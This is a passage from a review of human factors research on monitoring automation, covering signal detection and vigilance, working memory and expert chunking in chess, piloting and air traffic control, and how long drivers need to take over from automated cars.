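Suppose a pressure gauge fluctuates around 100 when a plant is healthy and around 120 when it has a fault. In both cases the standard deviation, the typical size of the fluctuations, is 10. Sensitivity is usually measured by d′, the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Here d′ is 20/10, or 2. The first row below shows the results for an operator who reports a fault whenever the reading is above 110.

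| Operator | Faulty readings reported | Normal readings reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports readings above 110 | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Becomes more cautious and reports only above 115 | 69% | 7% | 2 |
| Becomes less sensitive and still reports above 110 | 69% | 31% | 1 |

In the last row, the operator's impression of each reading is twice as noisy, with a standard deviation of 20. This could happen if the operator no longer remembered exactly what a normal reading looks like. Both changes reduce the share of faults the operator catches to 69%, so an experimenter who counts only misses can't tell them apart. Counting false alarms as well would distinguish them, because false alarms fall when the operator becomes more cautious and rise when the operator becomes less sensitive.

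Some caution is reasonable when faults are rare. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, gives the formula for the best criterion, β. This is how many times more likely a reading must be under a fault than under normal conditions before the person should report it:

β = (probability of normal ÷ probability of fault) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

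If one reading in 100 comes from a fault and the stakes on both sides are equal, β is 99, so the operator should report a fault only when the evidence is very strong. If the stakes for faults are 33 times as high, β falls to 3.

Gawron describes a vicious circle that could make an operator too cautious. The operator misses some weak signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and so demands stronger evidence and misses more. Training may start this process if it includes far more faults than the job does. Detection can get worse in this way without any failure of memory or attention.

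Raja Parasuraman used this distinction in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (1979) to show when memory matters. In some monitoring tasks, people can see everything they need to compare, such as two lines that should be the same length. In others, they see one item at a time and must compare it with a remembered standard. Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell during a watch only when people had to rely on memory and events came quickly, at about 30 a minute. In other conditions, people who detected fewer signals had mostly become more cautious about reporting them.

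On this evidence, memory load and time on watch together impair monitoring. Holding a standard in mind isn't too hard at first, but people get worse at using it when they have to do so every two seconds for a long time. An operator who checks a stream of readings against a remembered normal value would therefore be more likely to miss an abnormal reading than one whose gauges have the normal range marked.

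Later researchers have questioned how general this rule is. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 42 studies and found that the loss of sensitivity also depended on whether people judged a physical feature, such as brightness, or worked with symbols, such as digits. In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many apparent losses of sensitivity could be due to people becoming more cautious about reporting a signal.

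Their objection applies when false alarms are very rare. Suppose the faulty readings in the example averaged 140 instead of 120, and the operator moved the criterion from 125 to 135. The operator would catch 69% of faults instead of 93%, and the false alarm rate would fall from 0.6% to 0.02%. With only 100 normal readings, an experimenter would probably see at most one false alarm with either criterion. The operator would seem to have lost sensitivity, because detection fell while the number of false alarms hardly changed, even though only the criterion had moved.

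Researchers had taken the difference between tasks with and without a memory requirement as evidence that monitoring uses up several mental resources. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* also proposes an alternative, that monitoring instead uses up only one, the executive control that keeps a person's attention on the task. On this account, when that control runs low, people can still tell a fault from a normal reading, but their focus drifts more often. If this is right, even the best-known effect of memory load on vigilance may depend on the control of attention.

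### Do people with more working memory supervise better?

If working memory limits how well people monitor automation, people with more of it should do it better. *Modeling Human-Automation Team Performance in Networked Systems* (de Visser et al., 2010) found that differences in working memory capacity helped predict how well people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles.

The advantage of higher working memory capacity may shrink with experience. Gonzalez and Wimisberg (2007), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making*, tested people learning to run a simulated water purification plant. Capacity was related to their situation awareness, but less strongly as they practiced. The study shows that capacity can help someone follow a changing situation, but not that it helps people monitor automation, because the participants were controlling the plant themselves.

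Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin tested something closer to the out-of-the-loop problem in *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Performance and Trust with Various Degrees of Automation* (2017). They varied the degree of automation and whether its advice was correct. More automation helped when the advice was correct and hurt when it was wrong, as the routine-failure trade-off predicts. The harm was greater for people with less working memory.

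People with less working memory may have done worse because they found it harder to hold several facts in mind and compare the options, which checking the advice requires. But they also trusted the automation more, so they may have done worse because they didn't check its advice. In that case, the immediate cause was too little attention to the raw information. Both explanations could be true if people trust automation more because checking it is hard for them.

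Correlations like these can't separate limited working memory from poor attention as the cause. The usual tests of working memory capacity make people remember items while doing another task, so a high score requires good control of attention as well as storage. People with low scores also tend to have more trouble keeping their minds on demanding tasks. A person could therefore do badly on both the memory test and the monitoring task because their mind wanders.

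A correlation between working memory capacity and monitoring performance would not be enough to explain the out-of-the-loop problem, even if it came entirely from storage. Capacity would also have to matter more when people watch a task than when they do it by hand. If it helped equally in both cases, it would explain why some people perform better than others, but not why the same person performs worse after watching. Rovira and colleagues' finding gives some support for this difference, since capacity mattered more when people used a higher degree of automation and it was wrong.

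An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by loading people's memory directly. In *The Role of Working Memory in Supporting Drivers' Situation Awareness for Surrounding Traffic*, Johannsdottir and Herdman (2010) asked people in a driving simulator to keep track of the vehicles around them while doing a second task that loaded either visual and spatial memory or verbal memory. The visual and spatial load made them worse at tracking vehicles in front, while the verbal load affected their awareness of vehicles behind.

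This is stronger evidence that working memory matters, because the experimenters changed the load themselves. A second task also takes attention, but general distraction should have hurt awareness of traffic both ahead and behind, whichever task people did. The difference makes sense if drivers can see the traffic ahead but have to remember what they saw in the mirrors, perhaps partly in words.

The people in that experiment were driving, not monitoring automation. The closest finding for monitors is Wickens and Kessel's, that people detected failures less well while doing mental arithmetic. But that result fits both explanations, because arithmetic also takes attention away from the screen.

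## Can chunking and expertise get around the limits?

Experts can remember far more about a familiar situation than working memory alone could hold, because they recognize patterns and keep much of the detail in long-term memory. Working memory itself does not seem to grow with practice. Most of the evidence comes from people who were playing, flying or controlling traffic, so it is less clear how much expertise helps someone who has only been watching.

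Chunking saves room in working memory but can lose detail. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who needs milk, cheese, bread, oranges and bananas. "Dairy, bread and fruit" is three things to remember instead of five, but the shopper may come home with yogurt and apples. Similarly, an operator who remembers four readings as "engines normal" has room for other things, but may not notice later that one temperature has crept up within the normal range.

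A chunk loses nothing if long-term memory already holds its exact contents, as when four digits make a familiar year.

### Chess positions

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters could look at a position for about five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The table shows how many pieces each placed correctly after one five-second look.

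| Position | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| End of a real game (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |

When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master did not simply have a better memory. Later experiments found that strong players have a small advantage even with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns appear by chance.

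To find the chunks, Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance. Chase and Simon therefore treated longer pauses as boundaries between chunks, in both copying and recall.

They proposed that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, and that the player uses the label to find the contents in long-term memory. If a master remembers 20 pieces but has room for about five labels, each chunk must contain about four pieces.

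Remembering the particular game made little difference. In a further test, the master recognized four of nine positions from published games, and placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those four and 79% in the other five. Familiar patterns seem to have been enough for accurate recall, even when the master did not recognize the game.

### From seven digits to 82

An ordinary person can also learn to remember much more of one kind of material. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes a student, SF, who practiced repeating lists of digits for two years. The experimenters read out one digit per second and made the next list longer after a correct answer and shorter after a mistake.

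SF started with an average span of seven digits. By the fourth day he had reached eight or nine and thought he could go no further. On the fifth day SF, a good long-distance runner, began to remember digits as running times. For example, he could remember 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages for digits that could not be a race time, so 896 became a man aged 89.6. After 264 sessions his best span was 82 digits.

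His span for letters did not increase. Before he had begun to use ages, the experimenters gave him digits that he could not turn into running times, and his span fell by about 20%. It rose by more than 25% when every group could be a running time. He had learned a way to store digits, which did not increase his capacity for anything else.

SF needed more than meaningful groups to reach 80 digits. Another participant turned digits into dates and times, such as 9365342 into 3:42 p.m. on September 3, 1965, but tried to keep all the groups in working memory. She never got past four groups, or about 18 digits. SF also learned a fixed arrangement of places, with small groups inside larger ones, and linked each group of digits to its place. Chase and Ericsson call this arrangement a retrieval structure. At recall, he could go through the places in order and find what he had stored in each.

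This protected his memory from some interruptions. After hearing a list, SF recited the alphabet for 20 seconds and lost only the last group of three to five digits. The Petersons' students forgot most of their three letters after counting backward for about as long. But when SF had to repeat a random letter aloud after each group, while the digits were still coming, his performance fell by 35%. He normally worked out the meaning of one group while listening to the next, and the letters disrupted this.

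If operators work the same way, an alarm should do little harm to their memory when it comes just after they have made sense of the readings, and more when it comes while they are still reading.

### Templates and long-term working memory

Chase and Simon's theory could not explain all of this. Even in their own study, the master sometimes recalled more chunks than working memory should hold. Neil Charness later found that tasks that normally disrupt short-term memory did not make chess players forget positions. Two later theories therefore give long-term memory a larger role during the task itself.

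Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon proposed that patterns an expert sees very often develop into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. For a chess player, the core might be the usual arrangement of pieces in a certain opening, with slots for the pieces whose positions vary. A pilot's template for a landing might include the normal order of events, with slots for the wind, the speed and the runway.

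Gobet and Simon estimated that filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, compared with about eight seconds to learn a new chunk. In later experiments on a computer screen, masters placed as many as 15 pieces as a single chunk and usually used no more than three chunks, which fits the idea of a few large templates.

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch's theory of long-term working memory grew out of the work on digit span. They propose that experts can store new information in long-term memory quickly enough to use it in the task at hand, and need to keep only the cues for finding it in working memory. Gobet explains that, in this theory, experts add information to patterns they already know and attach it to retrieval structures like SF's.

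Both theories imply that an expert can return to a task after an interruption without having rehearsed everything. Ericsson and Kintsch relied partly on experiments by Murray Glanzer and colleagues, in which interruptions slowed people's reading but did little harm to their comprehension. A monitor who understood the situation before answering the phone should likewise be able to recover that understanding, as long as some cue leads back to it. It would still be out of date if the plant had changed during the call.

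Changing values are a harder case. In template theory, the person monitoring can put each new value into an existing slot, which should be quick enough for most gauges. But when the situation no longer fits the template, they have to learn a new pattern, which takes much longer than filling a slot.

In long-term working memory, a new value doesn't automatically erase the old one. After an hour's session, SF could recall almost all the groups of digits he had heard, but not their order. An operator who remembered every recent pressure reading but not which came last wouldn't know the current pressure. Experts would also need cues to how recent each value is, or some way of replacing the old values.

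These predictions are inferences from tasks in which the material did not change. A chess position stays the same while the player remembers it, and the digits in SF's list never changed. SF's practice therefore doesn't show that a person can train their running memory to hold 80 items. Chase and Ericsson themselves put running memory for digits at about three.

### Pilots' memory skill

The theories are easier to test in pilots if capacity and skill are measured separately. *New Measure of Complex Cognitive Abilities* (Doane, 2003) describes how to do this. In the capacity test, pilots saw a series of two to four attitude indicators, which show how an aircraft is tilted, and had to remember each one's angle and the number below it.

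To measure memory skill, Doane showed the pilots two cockpits for 40 seconds, had them count backward by threes, and then asked what the instruments had shown. In six trials, the second cockpit showed the same aircraft five to ten seconds after one or two control movements. In the other three, the cockpits were unrelated and their instruments conflicted, much like random chess positions. Counting backward should have kept the pilots from holding the readings in working memory, so good recall of the meaningful cockpits would show that they had used long-term memory.

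Expert pilots recalled the meaningful cockpits better than novices did, but their working memory capacity was about the same. Capacity and memory skill were also unrelated. This agrees with the digit experiment, in which practice improved storage in long-term memory but did not change working memory capacity.

In *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* (2004), Sohn and Doane used measures of working memory capacity and memory skill to predict pilots' situation awareness. The best predictor among novices was working memory capacity for spatial information, while among experts it was skill at remembering meaningful combinations of the aircraft's attitude and power. Sohn had found in an earlier thesis, *The Role of Expertise, Working Memory Capacity, and Long-Term Memory Retrieval Structure* (1999), that memory skill was especially important for experts with low working memory capacity.

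That is probably the most direct evidence that expertise can make up for limited working memory, but it is correlational. Experts who remember meaningful cockpits well may also understand flight better, and that understanding could improve both their memory and their situation awareness. In Doane's version of the awareness task, pilots chose controls to reach a certain heading, altitude and airspeed, then judged whether a later cockpit was consistent with reaching it. The task did not require them to monitor an autopilot for a long period.

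*Effects of working memory, attention, and expertise on pilots' situation awareness* (Cak, Say and Misirlisoy, 2020), which tested 36 professional pilots in a flight simulator, shows that capacity can still matter after years of practice. The study is based on Çak's (2011) doctoral thesis of the same title, which describes the flight. Bad weather forced the pilots to turn back, the direction displays switched off while they were waiting to land, and the airspeed and vertical speed displays later froze one after the other.

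The experimenters stopped the simulation twice, hid the instruments and asked 13 questions. They asked another eight while the pilots flew with the instruments visible, and timed the answers. The pilots also took tests of working memory, divided attention and inhibition (the ability to suppress a habitual response). Çak measured expertise by the hours each pilot had flown in that type of simulator.

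The table shows how strongly each factor predicted awareness when Çak took the other three into account. A weight of 1 would mean that a typical difference between pilots on that factor went with a typical difference in awareness.

| Factor | Instruments hidden | Instruments visible |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory capacity | 0.68 | No clear effect |
| Expertise | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Divided attention | No clear effect | 0.31 |
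| Inhibition | No clear effect | 0.26 |

When the instruments were hidden, capacity was the strongest predictor, even among professionals, partly because hiding the instruments turns the questions into a memory test. When pilots could look, the most experienced ones answered fastest, and capacity added nothing to the prediction once Çak had allowed for experience and attention. Çak reports a similar result from Gonzalez and Wimisberg's experiment with a simulated water plant, where capacity predicted awareness only when the display was hidden.

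Scores from the two kinds of question were not significantly related, so a pilot who remembered the hidden readings well was not necessarily quick to find the visible ones. People monitoring automation usually have their instruments in front of them, so the second column is more relevant. The first column applies when they need a value that is no longer on the screen.

The results may not hold for other groups. In a similar study of people who fly simulators, *Exploring the Effects of Working Memory Capacity, Attention, and Expertise* (Özcan, Çakır and Say, 2013), awareness was related to expertise and inhibition but not to working memory or divided attention.

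### What controllers remember

Air traffic controllers have to follow many similar values that keep changing, which laboratory studies suggest is the hardest kind of material. In *The Role of Memory in Air Traffic Control*, Gronlund, Dougherty and colleagues (1997) tested 18 experienced controllers who were working as instructors. The controllers ran busy simulated traffic, with about 13 aircraft on the screen at a time. About every ten minutes, the experimenters turned them away from the radar and asked them to mark the aircraft on a paper map.

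The controllers recalled 90% of the aircraft and placed most of them within about eight nautical miles of their true positions. When the experimenters identified an aircraft, the controllers gave its correct altitude 71% of the time. They were right about other details, such as speed, destination and aircraft type, only 42% of the time. In an earlier study by Means and colleagues, three controllers also remembered positions very well but recalled only 6% of the aircraft's speeds.

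Twelve positions are far more than four separate items, but the controllers showed little sign of remembering the aircraft in chunks. When Gronlund and colleagues asked which aircraft belonged together, the controllers circled about two groups of two or three, leaving over 60% of the aircraft they had recalled in no group. They also marked aircraft on the map at a steady rate, whereas recalling chunks should have produced quick bursts separated by pauses.

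Gronlund and colleagues think the controllers used their knowledge of the airspace to find each aircraft, much as SF used his arrangement of places to find digits. This would fit long-term working memory better than a small number of chunks. The method could have hidden some chunks, though, because having to write down a call sign or other label for each aircraft slowed the controllers down. A map also encourages people to search place by place.

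Expert controllers also reduce how much they need to remember. In the 1970s, Jean-Claude Sperandio found that they kept track of fewer variables for each aircraft as traffic increased, and concentrated on the most relevant ones. Suppose a controller follows six facts about each of four aircraft, or 24 in total. With eight aircraft, following only three facts about each keeps the total at 24. Controllers can manage more aircraft this way without having to remember more, but they may miss a problem that shows up only in a fact they have stopped following.

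V. David Hopkin argued in 1980 that forgetting may be as important a skill for controllers as remembering, since an aircraft's previous altitude could interfere with memory for its current one. Altmann and Gray thought decay would solve this problem. The controllers in Gronlund and colleagues' first experiment gave an outdated altitude only once, while Venturino's participants often gave the previous value.

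The comparison doesn't prove that controllers are better at forgetting old values. They could check each aircraft's current altitude on the radar until the simulation stopped, whereas Venturino's participants saw each value once. Fewer of the aircraft had changed altitude recently, so the controllers also had fewer old values to confuse with the new ones.

### Would expertise protect a monitor?

Experts recognize common patterns, know which readings matter and can often predict one reading from another, all of which should help them with monitoring. Moray points out that the parts of a man-made system are closely connected, so an operator who knows about one part usually knows something about its neighbors. Yntema's experiments suggested that orderly relations between variables make them easier to follow.

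Suppose an aircraft has four engines with three readings each. When all four are running normally, an experienced pilot can remember the 12 readings as one power setting. If one engine fails, the pilot can remember that three engines are normal and the fourth has three odd readings, which makes four items. But if a faulty computer shows false readings for all the engines, there may be no simple pattern to remember. Expertise should therefore help most with faults that are familiar or affect only part of a system.

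The random chess positions are an extreme example of lost structure, and real failures rarely scramble everything. Chase and Simon's other tests are a closer comparison. Some of their middle-game positions were taken partway through an exchange of pieces, and the master complained of not being able to get the "sense" of them. Chase and Simon also tested positions from published games with no exchange under way.

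| Positions | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in the middle of an exchange | 62% | 34% | 18% |
| None in the middle of an exchange | 81% | 49% | 33% |

The master lost 19 percentage points on the less settled positions, and the other two players lost 15 each. So the master kept most of the advantage when the structure was only partly disturbed. The evidence is rough because there was one player at each level and some of the less settled positions came from games between weaker players.

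Experts can also lose nearly all of their advantage when the elements are all familiar but in the wrong order. In a study by Ben Shneiderman that Chase and Ericsson describe, the most experienced programmers remembered 18 lines of a real computer program but only six lines of a scrambled one.

Expectations are a more serious danger, because an operator may not realize they are wrong. Moray says people treat events as evidence for a theory of what is causing them, which saves a great deal of effort when the theory is right but can lead to very bad decisions when it is wrong. An operator who believes a valve is closed may explain away a flow reading that shows it is open.

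Expectations also affect what people remember. Chase and Ericsson describe an experiment by Eisenstadt and Kareev with go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and stones. People saw the same arrangement twice, once as a position in each game, with the board rotated and the colors swapped to hide the repetition. They remembered almost twice as many of the stones that mattered in the game they thought they were looking at. If someone monitoring a system is wrong about what it is doing, they may not remember the readings that would correct them.

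General knowledge is also a poor substitute for a current reading. Gronlund and colleagues asked their controllers whether each answer came from memory or from what they knew about such flights. Answers from memory were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for answers from knowledge. The controllers probably relied on knowledge for the harder questions, which would exaggerate the difference. They were also generally overconfident, and an overconfident monitor has less reason to look again.

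As Bainbridge argued, the knowledge behind all these advantages fades without use. Under the retrieval formula in Schoppek's model, the odds of retrieving a rule that a pilot has stopped using halve by the time the memory is four times as old. The formula is a simplification, and Schoppek applied it to memories less than a few minutes old, so it cannot predict how fast a pilot's knowledge fades over years.

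Very little of this evidence comes from people monitoring automation. SF was trying to remember every digit, Çak's pilots were flying, and Gronlund and colleagues' controllers were directing traffic. We can only infer that experts who are just watching would interpret the readings as fully and store them as well as experts doing the task. Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because participants noticed the facts but understood them less well when a computer made the decisions.

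Experiments with air traffic controllers provide some evidence that experts need not act on something to remember it. Gronlund and colleagues had pilots request altitude changes on some flights and only make radio reports on others. Controllers remembered the altitude of 83% of the aircraft that had only made reports, 72% of those that had requested one change and 66% of those that had requested three. The differences were not significant, but they don't support the idea that more control leads to better memory. In a second experiment, controllers were not consistently better at remembering the aircraft they were actively keeping apart.

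Means and colleagues had found the opposite. Their controllers recalled twice as much about the aircraft they had controlled most. Even in Gronlund and colleagues' experiments, the controllers were responsible for all the traffic and had to decide whether each aircraft needed an instruction. A person watching a computer make those decisions might remember much less.

Other evidence on monitoring by experts is sparse but fairly encouraging. Ephrath and Curry's professional pilots detected every failure of the simulated autopilot, and Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the routine-failure trade-off among nuclear operators in realistic simulators. Pilots who only watched simulated flights also showed signs of using long-term working memory. However, none of these results shows how much expertise helped. To find out, an experimenter would have to give experts and novices the same failure, both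 after monitoring and after manual control, and see whether monitoring harmed the experts less.

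## How long does it take to regain control after passive monitoring?

Drivers of automated cars usually start to steer or brake within about three seconds of a warning. Understanding what is happening around them takes longer, 7 to 20 seconds in the most detailed laboratory test, and their steering may stay unsteady for 20 to 40 seconds. In a slow industrial plant, regaining control may take minutes. The first response hardly depends on working memory, but rebuilding a picture of the situation depends on it more because nobody can see everything at once.

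### The steps of a takeover

Merat and colleagues define the three positions a driver can be in as follows:

- In the loop: the driver is in physical control of the car and is monitoring the situation.
- On the loop: the driver is not in physical control but is monitoring the situation.
- Out of the loop: the driver is not monitoring the situation, with or without physical control of the car.

They treat these as points on a continuum. They define monitoring as understanding how the situation will develop, so just looking at the road isn't enough. A driver who grabs the wheel when an alarm sounds is therefore still out of the loop until they know what is happening.

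Suppose a car is driving itself along a highway and sounds an alarm because a crash is blocking the lane ahead. The driver has to notice the alarm, look back at the road, work out where the other cars are, decide whether to brake or change lanes, act, and then steady the car. Some of these steps overlap. In a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers looked up from what they were doing after about 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5, and checked the mirrors after about 3. These figures come from Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*

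Noticing an alarm takes no memory, but without an alarm the driver has to notice that the car is doing something wrong, which means remembering what it should be doing. After looking up, the driver can see the lane markings and the car in front immediately, but can look at only one mirror at a time. Once they turn to the left mirror, they have to remember what they saw in the right one. To tell whether a distant car is catching up, they may have to compare where it is now with where it was a few seconds ago.

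The driver decides what to do by combining all this with rules from long-term memory, such as when it is safe to change lanes. Acting depends mainly on whether the driver's hands are free. To steady the car, the driver relies on sight, feel and a learned sense of how far to turn the wheel.

### Time to the first response

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the time from a request or a critical event until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button to take control. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

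To find out what makes takeovers slower or faster, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device beforehand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Doing a visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
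| Getting a request rather than no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

The first row shows why takeover time is a poor measure of how hard a takeover is. Drivers take longer when they are given more time, perhaps because they check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment by Wu and colleagues that gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over. The average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. The drivers given 11 seconds could presumably have reacted as quickly as those given 3,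 but didn't need to.

Drivers who take over quickly can still control the car poorly. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, Sekadakis and Yannis combined 51 studies and found that faster takeovers were associated with harder braking and steering, more variation in lane position and moderately more crashes. Reacting quickly doesn't necessarily cause these crashes, since emergencies require fast reactions and are also more dangerous.

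The two meta-analyses conflict on how urgency and traffic relate to takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly in traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were about 37% longer for urgent requests and about 11% shorter with each step up in traffic volume. A direct experiment by Körber and colleagues (described below) supports Zhang and colleagues' finding on traffic.

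Most of this evidence comes from people who were not monitoring. In 458 of Zhang and colleagues' 520 average takeover times, drivers didn't have to watch the road until the car asked them to take over. In the other 62, drivers had to supervise the car, and they took 2.14 seconds on average to take over, compared with 2.80 seconds for the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the supervising drivers were faster because their situations were more urgent, they had less time and they were less likely to be holding something.

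Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. A few very slow responses skew the distribution to the right, and Zhang and colleagues note that the averages leave out drivers who never responded. In *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, a simulator study by the German insurers' accident research group (UDV), 60 people aged 20 to 76 took over after various distracting tasks. Among the highly distracted drivers, 90% had switched off the automation within seven to eight seconds.

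Fatigue causes some of these slow responses. In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, drivers in an automated car showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes. Drivers steering by hand showed them only if they were sleep-deprived, and after about 40 minutes. About 30% of the sleep-deprived drivers using automation were slower to switch it off when asked to take over, so an average across that whole group would understate their delay.

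### Time to an adequate picture

Lu and colleagues tested how long people need to take in the traffic around them. They showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane highway, seen from a car in the middle lane, including the view in its mirrors. Each video showed four or six other cars nearby. The videos lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, and viewers didn't know in advance how long each would be. After each video, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own car.

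People placed about the right number of cars after watching 7 seconds of video, and longer videos did not significantly improve this. Their errors in placing the cars did not shrink significantly after 12 seconds, but their judgments of speed still improved between 12 and 20 seconds, the length of the longest video. Eye tracking fits the idea that people first find the cars and then follow them. For the first few seconds, they divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors, but later they spent more time looking at the road ahead.

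Having to remember the cars probably added to these times. Viewers had to recall up to six cars after the screen went black, and Lu and colleagues excluded two people who had used their hands and fingers as a memory aid. Real drivers can look again, so they may need less time to know enough about the traffic. The speed judgments were also unusually hard because the other cars' speeds never differed from the viewer's by more than 2.5 meters per second. A car coming up much faster would be easier to spot.

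In other ways the test was easier than a real takeover. The viewers were watching from the start, with no phone to put down, and didn't have to steer. They only had to report the cars' positions and speeds, not work out which cars were dangerous.

A simulator study of hazard anticipation produced a similar figure. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016), drivers took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a place where a hazard, such as a hidden pedestrian, might appear. According to Lu and colleagues, they needed at least eight seconds to detect the hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. This comparison with manual driving makes the study better evidence on the out-of-the-loop problem than most measurements of takeover time.

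The German insurers' study also suggests that drivers respond before they understand the situation. Distracted drivers took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and speedometer, several seconds after most of them had switched off the automation. A glance doesn't prove that the driver understood what they saw, so understanding may take even longer.

Drivers can take even longer to fully stabilize their control of the car. Lu and colleagues cite simulator studies by Merat and colleagues (2014) and Desmond and colleagues (1998), which suggest that this may take up to 20 or 40 seconds. A driver can therefore know where all the other cars are and still steer worse than usual.

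At the speed of the car in Lu and colleagues' videos, 28 meters per second (about 63 miles per hour), these times correspond to long distances:

| Step | Time | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| Puts hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 42 m |
| Steers or brakes (average) | 2.72 s | 76 m |
| Knows how many cars are nearby | 7 s | 196 m |
| Anticipates hazards as well as a manual driver | 8 s | 224 m |
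| Knows where the cars are | 12 s | 336 m |
| Judges their relative speeds | 20 s or more | 560 m or more |
| Steers steadily again | up to 40 s | up to 1,120 m |

The times come from different experiments and all start from zero, so they should not be added together.

Whether a driver has enough time depends on what they need to do. Suppose a car traveling at 28 meters per second sounds an alarm seven seconds, or 196 meters, before it would reach a crashed vehicle. An average driver, responding after 2.72 seconds, has 120 meters left. Braking at a firm but manageable 4 meters per second squared, the car needs 28² ÷ (2 × 4), or 98 meters, to stop. So the driver can stop in time knowing little more than that something is in the way. To change lanes safely, they also need to know whether a car is coming up in the next lane, and many people would not know that yet.

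A driver may not realize how little they know. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they had seen enough of the video were not significantly more accurate at placing the cars than people who thought they hadn't.

### Mental load and looking away

If limited working memory caused slow takeovers, mentally busy drivers should respond much more slowly than others. Körber and colleagues tested this in 2016 with younger and older drivers, some of whom were talking on the phone when the alarm sounded, and also varied the amount of traffic. The table uses the results that Liang and colleagues list, averaged over the two age groups.

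| Traffic | No conversation | Phone conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.50 s | 2.69 s |
| Medium | 3.37 s | 3.48 s |
| Heavy | 3.47 s | 3.61 s |

The conversation slowed drivers by only about 0.15 seconds, while going from light to heavy traffic slowed them by almost a full second.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of mental load either. They looked at tasks that use working memory, such as comparing each new item in a sequence with one from a few steps earlier. Takeovers averaged 2.60 seconds with such tasks and 2.78 seconds without them. These averages come from different studies that also differed in other ways, so they don't show that mental load makes people faster. But Liang and colleagues say that mentally demanding tasks in particular tend to lengthen takeovers.

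Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, combined studies of cars that don't require the driver to monitor. They measured effects by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the times. In Körber and colleagues' experiment the spread was about 1.2 seconds, which gives a rough idea of what each effect means:

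| Comparison | Cohen's d | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Active task rather than monitoring | 0.66 | 0.8 s |
| Having to put something away | 0.63 | 0.75 s |
| Visual task rather than non-visual | 0.33 | 0.4 s |
| Task that uses different mental processes from driving | 0.10 | 0.1 s |

Looking away seems to delay the first response more than mental load does, but holding something delays it more than either. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, also found that tasks involving both the eyes and the mind slowed takeovers, and that tasks involving the hands as well slowed them more.

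Shi and Bengler use a theory of task switching by Rubinstein and colleagues to explain the effect of looking away. To change tasks, a person has to switch to the new goal and recall the new task's rules, then take in the situation, choose a response and carry it out. Someone listening to music can watch the road and so start some of these steps before the alarm, but someone playing Tetris on a screen can't, even though the game uses some of the same mental abilities as driving.

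Another, simpler reason is that a driver can stop a conversation as soon as the alarm sounds, but can't go back and see what they missed on the road. The first response also takes little working memory when the alarm is loud and the obstacle is in plain view.

Not every experiment fits this pattern. In a study by Yoon and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues also list, drivers took about 0.2 seconds longer to take over after a phone conversation than after watching a video. The result held for all seven kinds of alarm. If the drivers were holding the phone, having to put it down could explain the difference.

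Mental load may also impair takeovers in ways that takeover times don't measure. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers under high mental workload or with little time responded fast but braked or steered too hard. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, examined both the timing and quality of takeovers across 51 experiments. They found that other tasks made takeovers worse, particularly when the tasks needed the same resources as driving. In Johannsdottir and Herdman's experiment, loading drivers' memory made them less aware of the traffic. Mental load could therefore delay a driver's understanding of the situation without delaying the first turn of the wheel.

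### Why a plant can take minutes

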